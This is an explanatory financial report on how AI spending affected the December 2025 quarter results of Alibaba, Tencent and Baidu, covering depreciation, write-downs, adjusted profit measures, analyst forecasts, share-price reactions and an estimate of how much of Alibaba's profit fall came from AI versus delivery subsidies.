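# AI spending and profits at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu: the results for the last quarter of 2025

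## What the three companies reported, and how AI spending affects profit

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are three of China's largest internet companies, and all three now spend heavily on artificial intelligence (AI). Alibaba grew out of online shopping, Tencent out of messaging and games, and Baidu out of web search. In February and March 2026 they published their results for the December quarter, the three months to 31 December 2025. Alibaba and Baidu made far less profit than a year before, and the press took the results as a sign that AI spending was reducing the profits of China's large internet companies.

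Judging that claim requires some knowledge of accounting. The companies publish more than one profit figure, and AI spending can reduce profit immediately or over several years, depending on what the money buys.

### The three companies

Alibaba runs the online marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, where merchants pay it for advertising and other services. According to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), its Chinese e-commerce division made RMB 34.6bn in the quarter (US$1 was worth about RMB 7 at the end of 2025), while the whole group made RMB 23.4bn because most other divisions lost money. Both figures are adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's measure of operating profit before interest, tax, amortisation and certain other items. The cloud division, which rents out computing power, made RMB 3.9bn. In AI, Alibaba develops the Qwen models, offers consumers an assistant called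 the Qwen app, and designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head.

Tencent operates Weixin, the messaging app known abroad as WeChat, and publishes video games. Its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) shows that games, subscriptions and similar digital services brought in about half of its gross profit in the December quarter, and that advertising, payments and cloud services brought in most of the rest. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the services. Tencent uses AI to target advertisements, and also develops the Hunyuan models and the Yuanbao assistant.

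Baidu owns China's best-known search engine and controls the video service iQIYI, a separately listed subsidiary. Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports that traditional advertising and other older services brought in RMB 12.3bn of revenue, slightly more than the RMB 11.3bn from what the company now calls its AI-powered business. This business covers AI applications, AI-based advertising and an AI cloud, which Baidu describes as infrastructure and platform services for companies and the public sector. The announcement does not give separate profits for the old advertising and the AI business. Baidu's total operating profit for the quarter was only RMB 1.5bn, less than the RMB 2.1bn it earned in interest.

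### The headline figures

Reported profit here means net profit under US accounting standards (US GAAP) for Alibaba and Baidu, and under international standards (IFRS) for Tencent. Adjusted profit, which the companies call non-GAAP or non-IFRS in their announcements, is each company's own measure. It is reported profit without the items that the company considers a poor guide to its regular business, such as share-based pay, certain write-downs, and gains or losses on investments.

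| Company | Date of results (2026) | Revenue | Reported profit | Adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 26 February | RMB 32.7bn (down 4%) | RMB 1.8bn (down 66%) | RMB 3.9bn (down 42%) |
| Tencent | 18 March | RMB 194.4bn (up 13%) | RMB 58.3bn (up 14%) | RMB 64.7bn (up 17%) |
| Alibaba | 19 March | RMB 284.8bn (up 2%) | RMB 15.6bn (down 66%) | RMB 16.7bn (down 67%) |

All changes compare the December quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024. The profit figures for Baidu and Tencent include only the portion belonging to their own shareholders. Alibaba's also include outside investors' share of its subsidiaries' profits; without that share, its reported profit was RMB 16.3bn, down 67%. Alibaba's revenue growth looks weak partly because it had sold two retail businesses, Sun Art and Intime. Without them in either year's figures, revenue grew by 9%.

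Baidu's adjusted profit fell by 42%, the figure given in headlines, from RMB 6.7bn to RMB 3.9bn. Its reported profit fell by 66%, from RMB 5.2bn to RMB 1.8bn. Adjusted profit fell by RMB 2.8bn and reported profit by RMB 3.4bn, so the two falls are closer in money than in percentage terms. About half of the gap between the percentages arises because reported profit started from a lower figure. The rest comes from items that Baidu leaves out of adjusted profit, including RMB 0.7bn of severance pay and RMB 0.9bn of losses on investments. A much larger item, a write-down of RMB 16.2bn, does not affect either percentage because Baidu had charged it one quarter earlier.

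Tencent's profit rose from a year earlier, by 14% as reported and 17% as adjusted, so a headline that counts it among the companies whose profits had already shrunk is wrong for this quarter. Both measures fell by 8% from the September quarter, but Chinese players spend less on Tencent's games at the end of the year, so that drop is weak evidence about the effect of AI spending.

Tencent's promise to "more than double" spending applies only to what it calls its new AI products, such as the Hunyuan models and the Yuanbao assistant. It does not cover AI for Tencent's existing businesses, or capital expenditure, the money a company spends on assets that last for years. Capital expenditure does not measure AI spending either, because Tencent's definition includes land, offices and intellectual property as well as computers and data centres.

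Alibaba's two profit measures are almost equal because it removed RMB 14.3bn of investment gains and added back nearly as much, RMB 13.1bn, in write-downs and related items. Goodwill made up RMB 9.5bn of the write-downs. Goodwill is the part of the price of an acquired business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets, so this charge did not come from servers.

### Costs that reduce profit at once

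Researchers' pay reduces profit in the period when they do the work. Baidu's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, states that the company treats research and development as an expense when it incurs the cost, except for some software that it may record as an asset. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a similar split, in which most early-stage work is an immediate expense and some later development is not. If a company spends a year training a model that then fails, it has therefore already deducted most of the staff costs from its profit.

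Similarly, Alibaba records the cost of an advertisement as an expense in the period when the advertisement runs. A campaign to win users for a free AI assistant therefore reduces profit immediately by its full cost, even if those users stay for years and bring in money later. Tencent's selling and marketing expenses rose by 26% in the December quarter, which the company attributed mainly to promoting AI applications and games.

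Renting computing capacity also reduces profit quickly. A company that rents servers, or space for its own servers in another company's data centre (co-location), records the rent as an expense over the period of use, so cash and profit fall at roughly the same pace. Alibaba said its costs grew faster than its revenue partly because of higher bandwidth and co-location fees, which it linked to the growth of its cloud business.

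Pay in shares reduces reported profit, but all three companies add most or all of it back when they calculate adjusted profit. Tencent added back RMB 7.2bn in calculating its adjusted operating profit for the quarter. A researcher who takes half of a salary in shares therefore reduces adjusted profit by about half as much as one who takes the same salary entirely in cash. Alibaba has been granting staff fewer of its own shares and more long-term cash incentives, so more of its staff costs count against adjusted profit even if total pay stays the same.

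### Servers and depreciation

When a company buys servers, its profit does not change on the day of the purchase. It has exchanged one asset, cash, for another. It then charges the cost of the servers against profit in instalments over their useful life, and these instalments are depreciation. All three companies use the straight-line method for servers, which means equal instalments:

quarterly depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ (useful life in years × 4)

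In a hypothetical example, a company pays RMB 50bn in cash upfront for servers that it expects to last five years and then be worth nothing. Depreciation is RMB 10bn a year, which lowers each quarter's pre-tax profit by RMB 2.5bn, one twentieth of the cash paid. After twenty quarters, total depreciation equals the cash paid.

The effect builds up if the company keeps buying. Suppose it spends another RMB 50bn on the first day of every year. Depreciation is RMB 10bn in the first year, RMB 20bn in the second and RMB 30bn in the third, and it doesn't reach the annual spending of RMB 50bn until the fifth year. If the company then stops buying, it still has RMB 40bn of depreciation in the sixth year.

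Management estimates the useful life, and the estimate has a large effect on reported profit. For computer equipment, Alibaba uses three to five years and Baidu three to six, and both assume no resale value at the end. Tencent's *2025 Annual Report* gives two to ten years for "computer and other operating equipment", a range too wide to show how long Tencent expects an AI server to last. In the invented example, a three-year life would raise the quarterly charge to about RMB 4.2bn and a six-year life would lower it to about RMB 2.1bn, with the same cash payment in both cases. Two companies with identical machines can therefore report different profits, and a company that lengthens its estimate raises its profit in the short term.

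Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use. Until then, money spent on a data centre is recorded as construction in progress and does not reduce profit. Baidu records server depreciation partly under the cost of its services and partly under research and development, depending on what the servers are used for, so a rise in its research expenses may reflect server depreciation as well as staff costs.

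### Write-downs

When an asset loses value faster than its depreciation schedule assumes, the company may have to take a write-down, or impairment, which is an immediate charge that lowers the asset's value in the accounts. Alibaba and Baidu, which follow US standards, first add up the future cash they expect a group of assets to bring in, without discounting the later years. They reduce the assets to fair value, roughly the price a buyer would pay, only if this total is below the value in the accounts. Servers can therefore be worth less on the market than in the accounts for some time before a write-down becomes necessary. Tencent, which follows international standards, writes an asset down to the higher of its sale proceeds after costs and the value of keeping it in use, if that amount is below the value in the accounts. It can later reverse a write-down, except one on goodwill.

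Baidu took a charge of this kind, RMB 16.2bn, in the September quarter of 2025. It attributed the charge to external changes, "in particular the rapid iteration of AI technology", and to changes in its own operations. It calculated the written-down value by forecasting future cash flows, with revenue growth and the discount rate as the main assumptions. The size of a write-down therefore depends partly on management's judgement, as does the assumed life of a server.

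A write-down also makes later profits look better, because there is less value left to depreciate. Suppose the company in the example finds after two years that new chips have made its servers nearly obsolete. They are worth RMB 10bn, but the accounts still show them at RMB 30bn. The company writes off RMB 20bn at once and spreads the remaining RMB 10bn over three years, so the quarterly charge drops from RMB 2.5bn to about RMB 0.8bn. The company still deducts the full RMB 50bn from reported profit in the end, but it may not deduct all of it from adjusted profit. Baidu excludes write-downs of long-lived assets from its adjusted profit, and under that definition RMB 20bn of the servers' cost would never be deducted, either as a write-down or as depreciation. Baidu's own depreciation and amortisation, as counted for its adjusted figures, fell after its write-down, from RMB 2.2bn in the September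 quarter to RMB 1.8bn in the December quarter.

Alibaba defines adjusted profit differently. It excludes write-downs of goodwill, investments and intangible assets but does not mention equipment, so a write-down of servers would probably still reduce adjusted profit, although a catch-all category of "others" could cover it. Adjusted profits are therefore safer to compare within one company over time than between companies.

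### Cash and the delay before profit falls

Free cash flow shows spending on servers much sooner than profit does. Baidu uses the simplest definition, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Alibaba does not subtract spending on office campuses and land, and it leaves out deposits that merchants pay in to compensate buyers. Tencent also subtracts payments for media content and leases, which makes its definition the strictest of the three. In the invented example, free cash flow falls by the full RMB 50bn in the quarter in which the company pays for the servers, and the servers do not reduce it again over the next five years.

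Spending can thus take quarters or years to reduce profit, and the balance sheets suggest that a good deal of the cost was still to come at the end of 2025. Tencent's property, plant and equipment grew 87% during the year, from RMB 80.2bn to RMB 149.9bn. Its quarterly depreciation of such assets (together with a small amount of investment property) rose only 36%, from RMB 5.8bn to RMB 7.9bn. Some of the new assets may be buildings, which Tencent depreciates over 20 to 50 years. But a server that goes into service in December adds its full price to the year-end balance and at most one month of depreciation to the quarter. The remaining depreciation falls in later years.

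At Alibaba, the line that combines depreciation with write-downs of equipment and some land costs rose by RMB 3.5bn, from RMB 7.2bn to RMB 10.7bn, in a quarter when adjusted EBITA fell by RMB 31.5bn. Because depreciation spreads the cost of servers over several years, servers bought in the December quarter can hardly explain such a large fall in profit in the same quarter. If AI was the cause, most of the fall must have come from pay, marketing and rent, or from machines bought in earlier years. Tencent's rising profit likewise doesn't prove that its AI spending was cheap, since depreciation on the servers it bought in 2025 will reduce its profit from 2026 onwards, even if it buys no more.

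## Three explanations of the results, and how investors reacted

Analysts, executives and journalists explained the December-quarter results in three ways. Some argued that AI spending was cutting profits and shareholder payouts before the companies had shown that it would earn a return. Executives at Alibaba and Tencent, and some analysts who recommended the shares, called the spending early investment in a growing market. Much of the financial press attributed most of the damage to other causes, chiefly delivery subsidies at Alibaba and falling search advertising at Baidu.

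More than one of these explanations can be true. A company can lose a lot on food delivery and less on AI in the same quarter, and the AI may still earn a good return five years later. At least one analyst blamed AI for Tencent's prospects and delivery for Alibaba's results.

### AI costs ahead of proven returns

The case against the spending is easiest to make about Tencent, because its games, advertising and payments businesses were all growing and AI was the main new cost reducing its profit. In *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*, an article for the news site KrASIA, Lin expected the spending to lead to "slower profit conversion and weaker capital returns before monetization is fully proven", meaning that less of each extra yuan of revenue would become profit and Tencent would spend less on share buybacks. Tencent had spent RMB 18bn on its new AI products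 in 2025, including RMB 7bn in the December quarter, and planned to more than double the annual figure. Lin accepted that Tencent could afford this, but objected that nothing in the 2025 results proved the new products could ever earn as much as games, advertising or payments.

Zhu, Gou and Kang (2026), analysts at the broker Bernstein, estimated the effect on profit in *Tencent Fourth Quarter*. They assumed that revenue would grow by about 11% in 2026 and that gross profit as a share of revenue would rise by one or two percentage points. Gross profit would then increase by RMB 55bn to RMB 63bn. If spending on new AI products reached 2.2 to 2.5 times its 2025 level, the extra spending would absorb RMB 22bn to RMB 27bn of that increase, or between a third and a half. After allowing for increases in Tencent's other costs, they estimated that operating profit would grow by a middle to high single-digit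 percentage, compared with 17% in the December quarter on Tencent's adjusted measure. They wrote that investors would have to believe in the promise of later gains.

Yet Zhu and colleagues cut their share price target only from HK$820 to HK$790, still 44% above the market price. They expected AI to slow Tencent's profit growth in 2026 but thought the shares were cheap anyway.

The same argument is harder to apply to Alibaba. *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs* (2026), from the website China Internet Watch, contrasted Alibaba's shrinking margins with those of Tencent, which had built AI into products that already made money. But it attributed Alibaba's fall to a combination of quick commerce (the delivery of meals and goods within about an hour), AI infrastructure and spending on user experience, and gave no figure for any of them. The contrast with Tencent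 could also weaken. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts on 18 March that revenue might grow faster than profit in 2026 because of the new AI products, according to Moomoo's machine-made transcript, *Tencent Q4 2025 earnings conference call*.

In May, after the next set of results, the Chinese business magazine Caixin made a broader version of the same argument in *Spending on AI, New Businesses Eats Into Profits of China's Tech Giants* (2026). It attributed lower profits to spending on AI, cloud services and winning users, as well as to weak demand and the subsidy war in instant delivery.

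### Early investment in a growing market

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the fullest argument for the spending on the company's results call on 19 March. According to Moomoo's *Alibaba Group Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*, he noted that companies have traditionally spent only about 5% of their revenue on cloud services and software. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, are starting to do ordinary office work. Wu concluded that the market open to Alibaba would grow to several times its present size, presumably because customers would pay for work as well as software. He therefore set a goal of more than US$100bn a year in cloud and AI revenue from outside customers within five years.

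Wu had some evidence of demand. Use of Model Studio, Alibaba's platform for paid access to AI models, had grown sixfold in three months, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model reads or writes). Revenue from AI products had at least doubled year on year for ten quarters in a row. But these figures are weak evidence of profit, because prices may fall as quickly as use rises if several suppliers compete for the same customers.

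Toby Xu, Alibaba's chief financial officer, presented the fall in cash flow as a choice. He said Alibaba was reinvesting its cash to lead in both AI and quick commerce, and that US$42.5bn of net cash gave it the confidence to continue. He cited investment in technology, as well as quick commerce, as a reason for the fall in adjusted EBITA. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, similarly called his company's AI costs "upfront investments" and warned of a delay before they brought a return.

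Executives benefit if investors accept this explanation. The investment research firm Morningstar has less at stake, and its *Alibaba Earnings* also supported the strategy, even though the quarter's adjusted EBITA had fallen short of the firm's forecast. Morningstar valued Alibaba at US$258 per US share, about twice the market price after the results. It thought the market gave too much weight to the short-term pressure that AI and quick commerce put on earnings, and too little to what AI might eventually earn.

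Analysts value a company by estimating its profits or cash flows for many years ahead, discounting the later years because money received later is worth less, and adding up the results. A bad quarter, or even two bad years, takes away only a small part of the total if the later forecasts stay the same. Morningstar kept its later forecasts largely unchanged. It expected cloud revenue of RMB 656bn in the year to March 2031 and an adjusted EBITA margin of 20% by the year to March 2035. In the December quarter, the cloud division had revenue of RMB 43.3bn and a margin of 9%. To meet those forecasts, revenue would have to grow to almost four times its current annual rate, and the margin would have to more than double.

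Morningstar also assumed that quick commerce would become profitable by the year to March 2029, so its valuation depends on a delivery business as well as on AI. It rated the uncertainty of its estimate as high. The US$258 figure depends heavily on distant forecasts, which the December quarter's results could not confirm or rule out.

### Delivery subsidies and lost advertising

Caixin's *Alibaba Profit Plunges 67% as Costly Delivery Push Hits Margins* (2026) attributed the fall to heavy investment in rapid delivery amid weak consumer spending and strong competition. Lin's *Alibaba earnings come under pressure despite AI and cloud gains* reached a similar conclusion and gave the figures behind it. Alibaba's sales and marketing costs rose from 15.2% of revenue to 25.3% as it spent more on promotions and user incentives. That rise of about ten percentage points equals almost RMB 29bn of the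 quarter's revenue, close to the RMB 31.5bn fall in adjusted EBITA. Free cash flow fell by 71% to RMB 11.3bn, which Alibaba attributed mainly to quick commerce.

Alibaba's cloud division, which sells AI services to other companies, increased its adjusted EBITA by 25%. That somewhat weakens the argument that AI hurt Alibaba's profits, but the company records the costs of its Qwen models and consumer assistant in a different division. Alibaba's marketing costs also include promotion of the assistant.

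If subsidies are the main cause, profit should recover when Alibaba reduces them. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected delivery losses to narrow as early as the March quarter and continued to recommend the shares (Qu, 2026, *Alibaba Shares Fall After Earnings Miss*).

At Baidu, the alternative explanation was weak advertising in a poor economy. Glover (2026), in *Baidu Stock Is Falling. The AI Boom Can't Fix This Problem*, an article for the financial magazine Barron's, blamed it for the fall in both revenue and profit. Revenue from the AI-powered business rose by 48%, but not enough to make up for the decline in the older business. Lin, in *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth*, also pointed to costs that had little to do with AI spending, such as severance pay and a larger allowance for customers who might not pay their bills.

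Advertising and AI may not be separate causes, however. Caixin's *Baidu Profit Plunges 42% as AI Push Erodes Core Ad Business* (2026) argued that Baidu's move into AI was reducing its search advertising faster than the new business could grow. A search engine that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to click on links, including paid ones. AI would then have lowered Baidu's profit by reducing revenue, separately from what the company spent on servers and researchers. Caixin also mentioned the weak economy and competition from short-video apps, which had put pressure on search advertising since the second quarter of 2024 and would have hurt Baidu even without AI.

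### Forecasts and share prices

All three companies' shares fell after the results. A share price already reflects what investors expect, so the forecasts matter as much as the change from a year earlier. The table compares the results with analysts' average forecasts, which the data firms FactSet (for Baidu) and LSEG (for Alibaba and Tencent) collected. The forecasts come from Glover's article for Baidu, Lin's for Alibaba, and Reuters' *Tencent's quarterly revenue rises 13% on gaming, AI demand* (2026) for Tencent.

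| Company | Revenue (forecast) | Profit (forecast) | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | RMB 32.74bn (32.66bn) | Reported: RMB 1.78bn (2.81bn) | US shares down 5.7% on 26 February |
| Tencent | RMB 194.4bn (193.5bn) | Reported: RMB 58.26bn (57.75bn) | Hong Kong shares down 6.8% on 19 March |
| Alibaba | RMB 284.8bn (290.7bn) | Adjusted, per US share: RMB 7.09 (11.64) | US shares down 7.1% on 19 March |

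Whether a company beat its forecast can depend on the measure. Baidu's reported profit was far below expectations, but its adjusted earnings per share were 3.4% above the forecast in Zacks' *Baidu's Q4 Earnings Beat Estimates Despite Revenue and Profit Decline* (2026). Tencent beat the forecasts for revenue and reported profit by less than 1% each, but its adjusted profit of RMB 64.69bn was slightly below the RMB 64.93bn forecast in Newsquawk's *Tencent (0700 HK) Q4* (2026).

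Investors' reaction to Baidu's results is hard to measure. Its US shares fell on 26 February, closing at US$125.15, according to Dou (2026), in *Baidu's Net Profit Plummets 65% in Fourth Quarter*. Part of that fall may have matched a 4.3% fall in Hong Kong earlier that day, which probably happened before the results came out. Wallstreetcn's news flash, *Baidu Group's fourth-quarter revenue is RMB 32.74 billion* (2026), is timed 09:05, apparently in UTC, which is about an hour after trading ends in Hong Kong. If so, investors there could not respond until the next day, when the shares rose by 0.2%.

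Tencent's shares fell by as much as 6.5% during trading on 19 March, according to Lin. *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (Zheng, 2026) reported that they closed 6.8% lower, at HK$513. Hong Kong's main index, the Hang Seng, lost 2% that day, so a weak market explains some of the fall. Alibaba's US shares closed at US$124.90 that evening. Its Hong Kong shares traded 4.8% lower the next morning, while an index of technology shares was down 1.2%.

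The falls in share prices removed an estimated HK$340bn (US$44bn) from Tencent's market value, a little over US$22bn from Alibaba's and just under US$3bn from Baidu's. The Tencent figure is 6.8% of its market value before the fall, which Zhu and colleagues gave as about HK$5,013bn. Alibaba's adjusted profit, divided by its adjusted profit per US share, implies the equivalent of roughly 2.4bn such shares, each of which lost about US$9.50. The Baidu figure was calculated the same way.

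### Why the share prices don't settle the argument

Alibaba missed its forecasts for revenue and profit on the same day, and all three explanations are compatible with the fall in its shares. Investors may have been alarmed by the cost of AI, the cost of delivery, or customers buying less. The size of the fall shows that they were thinking beyond one quarter. Adjusted profit was RMB 4.55 per US share below the forecast, or about US$0.65, and the share price fell by almost fifteen times as much. Morningstar would call that an overreaction to a temporary problem, but the fall would also make sense if investors thought the problem would last, and only later profits can show who was right.

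Tencent's fall looks like better evidence that investors objected to AI spending, because its results were close to forecasts and the main news was about future costs. The order of events supports this. Shares in Prosus, an Amsterdam-listed investment company that owns a large stake in Tencent, trade after the Hong Kong market has closed. Newsquawk noted a modest rise in Prosus shares minutes after Tencent published its figures. Later that day they fell by 4%, according to The Star's *Tencent to double AI spending after 13% growth*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Zhu and colleagues attributed the reaction to lower expectations for Tencent's 2026 profit.

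However, investors had bought heavily into Tencent the previous week, hoping for gains from AI agents, and The Star reported that executives then gave them no concrete investment targets or specific products to be excited about. Some sellers may therefore have accepted the spending but wanted a more convincing AI plan. Tencent also said it would buy back fewer shares, which reduces a steady source of demand for them. The fall in the price combines all of these reactions, so at most it shows that investors doubted the return on the spending, and they could be wrong.

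Alibaba's next results, in May, show how loosely its share price follows its current profit. Adjusted profit for the March quarter was RMB 86m, compared with a forecast of RMB 14.4bn, according to The Standard's *Alibaba adjusted net profit plummets 99.7pc to 86m yuan* (2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reported the company's first operating loss since 2021 and a warning from Wu that it would probably spend far more on AI than planned. According to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba bets on AI's future. Tencent is cashing in now*, the shares rose 7.5% that day after Wu described the return on AI spending over the next three to five years as "extremely clear". The shares had fallen in March after a much smaller miss.

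### The points in dispute

At Alibaba, the disagreement is over how much of the fall in adjusted EBITA came from AI and how much from delivery. At Baidu, the causes are harder to separate because AI may have damaged the advertising business that pays for it, and because the company took a large write-down one quarter earlier. Tencent's accounts have fewer complicating factors, so its later results should show more clearly how much AI costs can slow a company whose other businesses are growing.

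For the spending to be a good investment, cloud services have to earn more than the machines behind them cost, and the companies have to find a way to make money from assistants that people use for free. The companies also need enough advanced chips to meet the demand that Wu described, and enough cash to keep buying them until the returns arrive.

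## Alibaba: how much of the profit fall came from AI

AI probably caused between 15% and 37% of the fall in Alibaba's operating profit in the December quarter, and quick commerce caused most of the rest. The range is wide because Alibaba did not report the costs of its AI models and assistant separately until August 2026. By then quick commerce was no longer reducing profit, and the quarterly loss on AI models and applications had grown over the previous year by almost as much as adjusted EBITA had fallen.

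### The fall by division

Adjusted EBITA fell by RMB 31.5bn, from RMB 54.9bn to RMB 23.4bn. Alibaba published the figure for each division, so the sum is easy to reconstruct (in RMB billion):

| Division | December quarter 2024 | December quarter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese e-commerce, including quick commerce | 60.4 | 34.6 | −25.8 |
| All others, including the Qwen assistant | −3.2 | −9.8 | −6.6 |
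| Unallocated costs | −0.2 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Eliminations between divisions | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Cloud | 3.1 | 3.9 | +0.8 |
| International e-commerce | −5.0 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| Total | 54.9 | 23.4 | −31.5 |

The fall in profit from Chinese e-commerce was equal to 82% of the total fall. The business's main source of income, the fees merchants pay for advertising and other services (customer management revenue), rose by 1%. Profit fell because the business spent more on what Alibaba described as "investment in quick commerce, user experiences, and technology".

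In the December quarter, "All others" included the Qwen assistant, the Freshippo supermarkets, the logistics company Cainiao, the map service Amap, the workplace app DingTalk, and businesses in health, film and games. Alibaba attributed the segment's larger loss mainly to investment in "technology businesses". Cainiao and the film business improved at the same time, so spending on technology must have reduced the segment's result by more than the RMB 6.6bn in the table.

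Alibaba's reported expenses also suggest that AI was not the main cause. Sales and marketing expenses rose by RMB 29.3bn, more than the entire fall in Chinese e-commerce profit, and Alibaba attributed the rise mainly to spending on user experience in that division. Product development expenses, which include most research salaries, rose by only RMB 0.8bn, and general and administrative expenses fell by RMB 2.5bn.

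Alibaba's cost of revenue rose by RMB 7.0bn, which the company attributed to delivery logistics and the cloud business's bandwidth and co-location fees. But the sale of Sun Art and Intime removed roughly RMB 19bn of revenue (the difference between growth of 2% and like-for-like growth of 9%) and, since retailers have thin margins, nearly as much cost. Costs in the businesses that Alibaba kept therefore rose by much more than the published figures show, and some of that extra increase could be the cost of running AI models.

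### The delivery war

JD.com, an online retailer, began delivering restaurant meals in February 2025, challenging Meituan, the largest company in the business. Alibaba already owned a delivery service, Ele.me. At the end of April it launched Taobao Instant Commerce, which put delivery inside its main shopping app, and a subsidy war between the three companies followed. More was at stake than the profit on meals, because people order food far more often than they buy clothes or phones, and a shopping app they open for lunch has more chances to sell them something else.

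Monthly users of the Taobao app grew by a double-digit percentage in the December quarter, and Alibaba attributed part of that growth to delivery. But the extra users had not yet brought in much money. Customer management revenue rose 1%, which Alibaba attributed mainly to a higher take rate (the share of each sale it keeps), and it reported weaker transaction activity.

The war affects several lines of the accounts. Alibaba deducts some subsidies directly from quick commerce revenue, which still grew by 56% to RMB 20.8bn, and records others as marketing. Deliveries add to logistics costs. When Alibaba renamed Ele.me, it also gave the staff new awards to keep them from leaving. These awards were the main reason cash-settled share-based pay, which adjusted EBITA does not add back, rose from about RMB 0.5bn to RMB 2.5bn.

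Alibaba's division tables give revenue for quick commerce but no profit, so its losses have to be estimated. Analysts at the bank UBS put the loss at about RMB 9bn for the September quarter of 2026, according to *瑞银：阿里巴巴-W(09988)云业务增长强劲 经调整EBITA胜预期* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 中金在线. AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the results call, gives the e-commerce group's adjusted EBITA for the same quarter as RMB 38.9bn, up 243% from a year earlier, primarily because quick commerce lost less. That implies the group earned about RMB 11.3bn in the September quarter of 2025. If quick commerce explains the whole improvement of RMB 27.6bn, it lost roughly RMB 37bn in the 2025 quarter. The real loss was probably somewhat smaller, because Alibaba's overseas and wholesale businesses also improved.

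The same reasoning gives a rougher figure for the December quarter of 2025. If the rest of Chinese e-commerce earned as much as it did a year earlier, delivery lost about RMB 26bn more than in the December quarter of 2024. Any extra spending on technology or user experience outside delivery would lower that estimate.

### A range for AI's share

The simplest estimate assigns the whole decline in "All others" to AI. That gives RMB 6.6bn, or 21% of the fall in adjusted EBITA.

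This estimate may be too high, because Alibaba's "technology businesses" include more than AI models and assistants. When Alibaba later separated its AI labs from the rest of the group, the labs accounted for RMB 10.6bn of a RMB 14.7bn decline in the June quarter of 2026, or 73%. Applying the same proportion to the December quarter lowers the estimate to RMB 4.8bn, or 15%.

The estimate may also be too low. Some of the unallocated costs could be AI costs, and "technology" is one of the three reasons Alibaba gave for the decline in e-commerce profit. The total rises to RMB 11.8bn, or 37% of the fall, if we include the whole RMB 2.6bn rise in unallocated costs and guess that AI caused a tenth of the e-commerce decline. For AI to explain half of the fall, it would have to account for a quarter of the e-commerce decline and all of the change in the other two lines. That seems unlikely, because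 marketing spending rose by more than the e-commerce division's profit fell.

The AI labs and applications lost RMB 3.2bn in the June quarter of 2025 and RMB 13.9bn in the June quarter of 2026. If the loss grew steadily, it was roughly RMB 8.5bn in the December quarter of 2025. That would account for only 27% of the fall in profit, even if these businesses had lost nothing in the December quarter of 2024.

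All these figures include AI's costs but not its benefits. For example, better ad targeting may have helped Alibaba raise its take rate, and any such gain is already included in the e-commerce result.

### The goodwill write-down and Ant Group

Reported profit fell by RMB 30.8bn, almost as much as adjusted EBITA, but it includes some items that adjusted EBITA leaves out.

The largest of these charges was the goodwill write-down of RMB 9.5bn. It accounts for only RMB 3.3bn of the fall, because Alibaba had also written off RMB 6.2bn of goodwill in the same quarter of 2024. Both write-downs related to businesses in "All others". They are unlikely to have come from Qwen, because goodwill arises from acquisitions and Alibaba developed Qwen itself.

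Ant Group had a slightly larger effect. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant, which runs the payment service Alipay, and includes that share of Ant's profit in its own. Alibaba's share of the profit fell by 91%, from RMB 4.5bn to RMB 0.4bn, which accounts for 13% of the fall in Alibaba's reported profit. Alibaba records Ant's results one quarter late, so the RMB 0.4bn covers July to September 2025.

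Alibaba attributed Ant's lower profit mainly to a fall in the value of certain investments and to spending on "new growth initiatives, including user growth, and technologies". AI is presumably among those technologies, but Alibaba did not name it or say how much of the decline came from each cause. Later results suggest that the investments mattered a good deal. Alibaba's share of Ant's profit recovered to RMB 3.5bn in the September quarter of 2026, up 27% from a year earlier, according to now財經's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. Investment gains produced the increase, even though Ant spent more on technology and new businesses.

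### Profit in 2026

Alibaba's profit measures moved in different directions after December, as the following table shows. Each percentage is the change from the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Adjusted EBITA | Reported profit | Adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | RMB 23.4bn (down 57%) | RMB 15.6bn (down 66%) | RMB 16.7bn (down 67%) |
| March 2026 | RMB 5.1bn (down 84%) | RMB 23.5bn (up 96%) | RMB 0.1bn (down 99.7%) |
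| June 2026 | RMB 27.3bn (down 30%) | RMB 10.4bn (down 75%) | RMB 20.7bn (down 38%) |
| September 2026 | RMB 32.6bn (up 260%) | RMB 64.4bn (up 213%) | RMB 19.9bn (up 92%) |

Reported profit is the least useful of the three for judging AI costs, because Alibaba owns large stakes in other companies and reported profit includes changes in their market value. In the March quarter, reported profit nearly doubled while adjusted profit almost disappeared. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q4 2026 earnings summary* attributes the rise to gains on shareholdings and to losses on disposals a year earlier. But Alibaba made an operating loss of RMB 0.8bn in the same quarter, compared with a profit of RMB 28.5bn a year earlier, according to MetaTrader's *Alibaba Q4 Earnings Fall Short of Estimates, Revenues Rise Y/Y*.

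Delivery and AI both contributed to that loss. Quartr attributes the fall in adjusted EBITA to technology, quick commerce and user experience. Quick commerce revenue was still growing fast, up 57%. Alibaba also began a Chinese New Year campaign for the Qwen app on 6 February, and most or all of its cost fell within the quarter.

### New divisions and the June quarter

Alibaba changed its divisions in its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). A new division, AI Labs and Applications, contains the model developers, the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork, an AI agent for office work, all previously in "All others". The cloud division absorbed the chip designer T-Head. Chinese and international e-commerce merged, together with Freshippo and parts of Cainiao.

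The new figures are not directly comparable with those for the December quarter. For example, quick commerce revenue rose from RMB 20.8bn in the December quarter to RMB 53.3bn in the June quarter of 2026, mostly because the later figure includes Freshippo and the delivery business of Alibaba's online supermarket. Alibaba recalculated the June quarter of 2025 on the new basis, so the comparison with a year earlier is sound.

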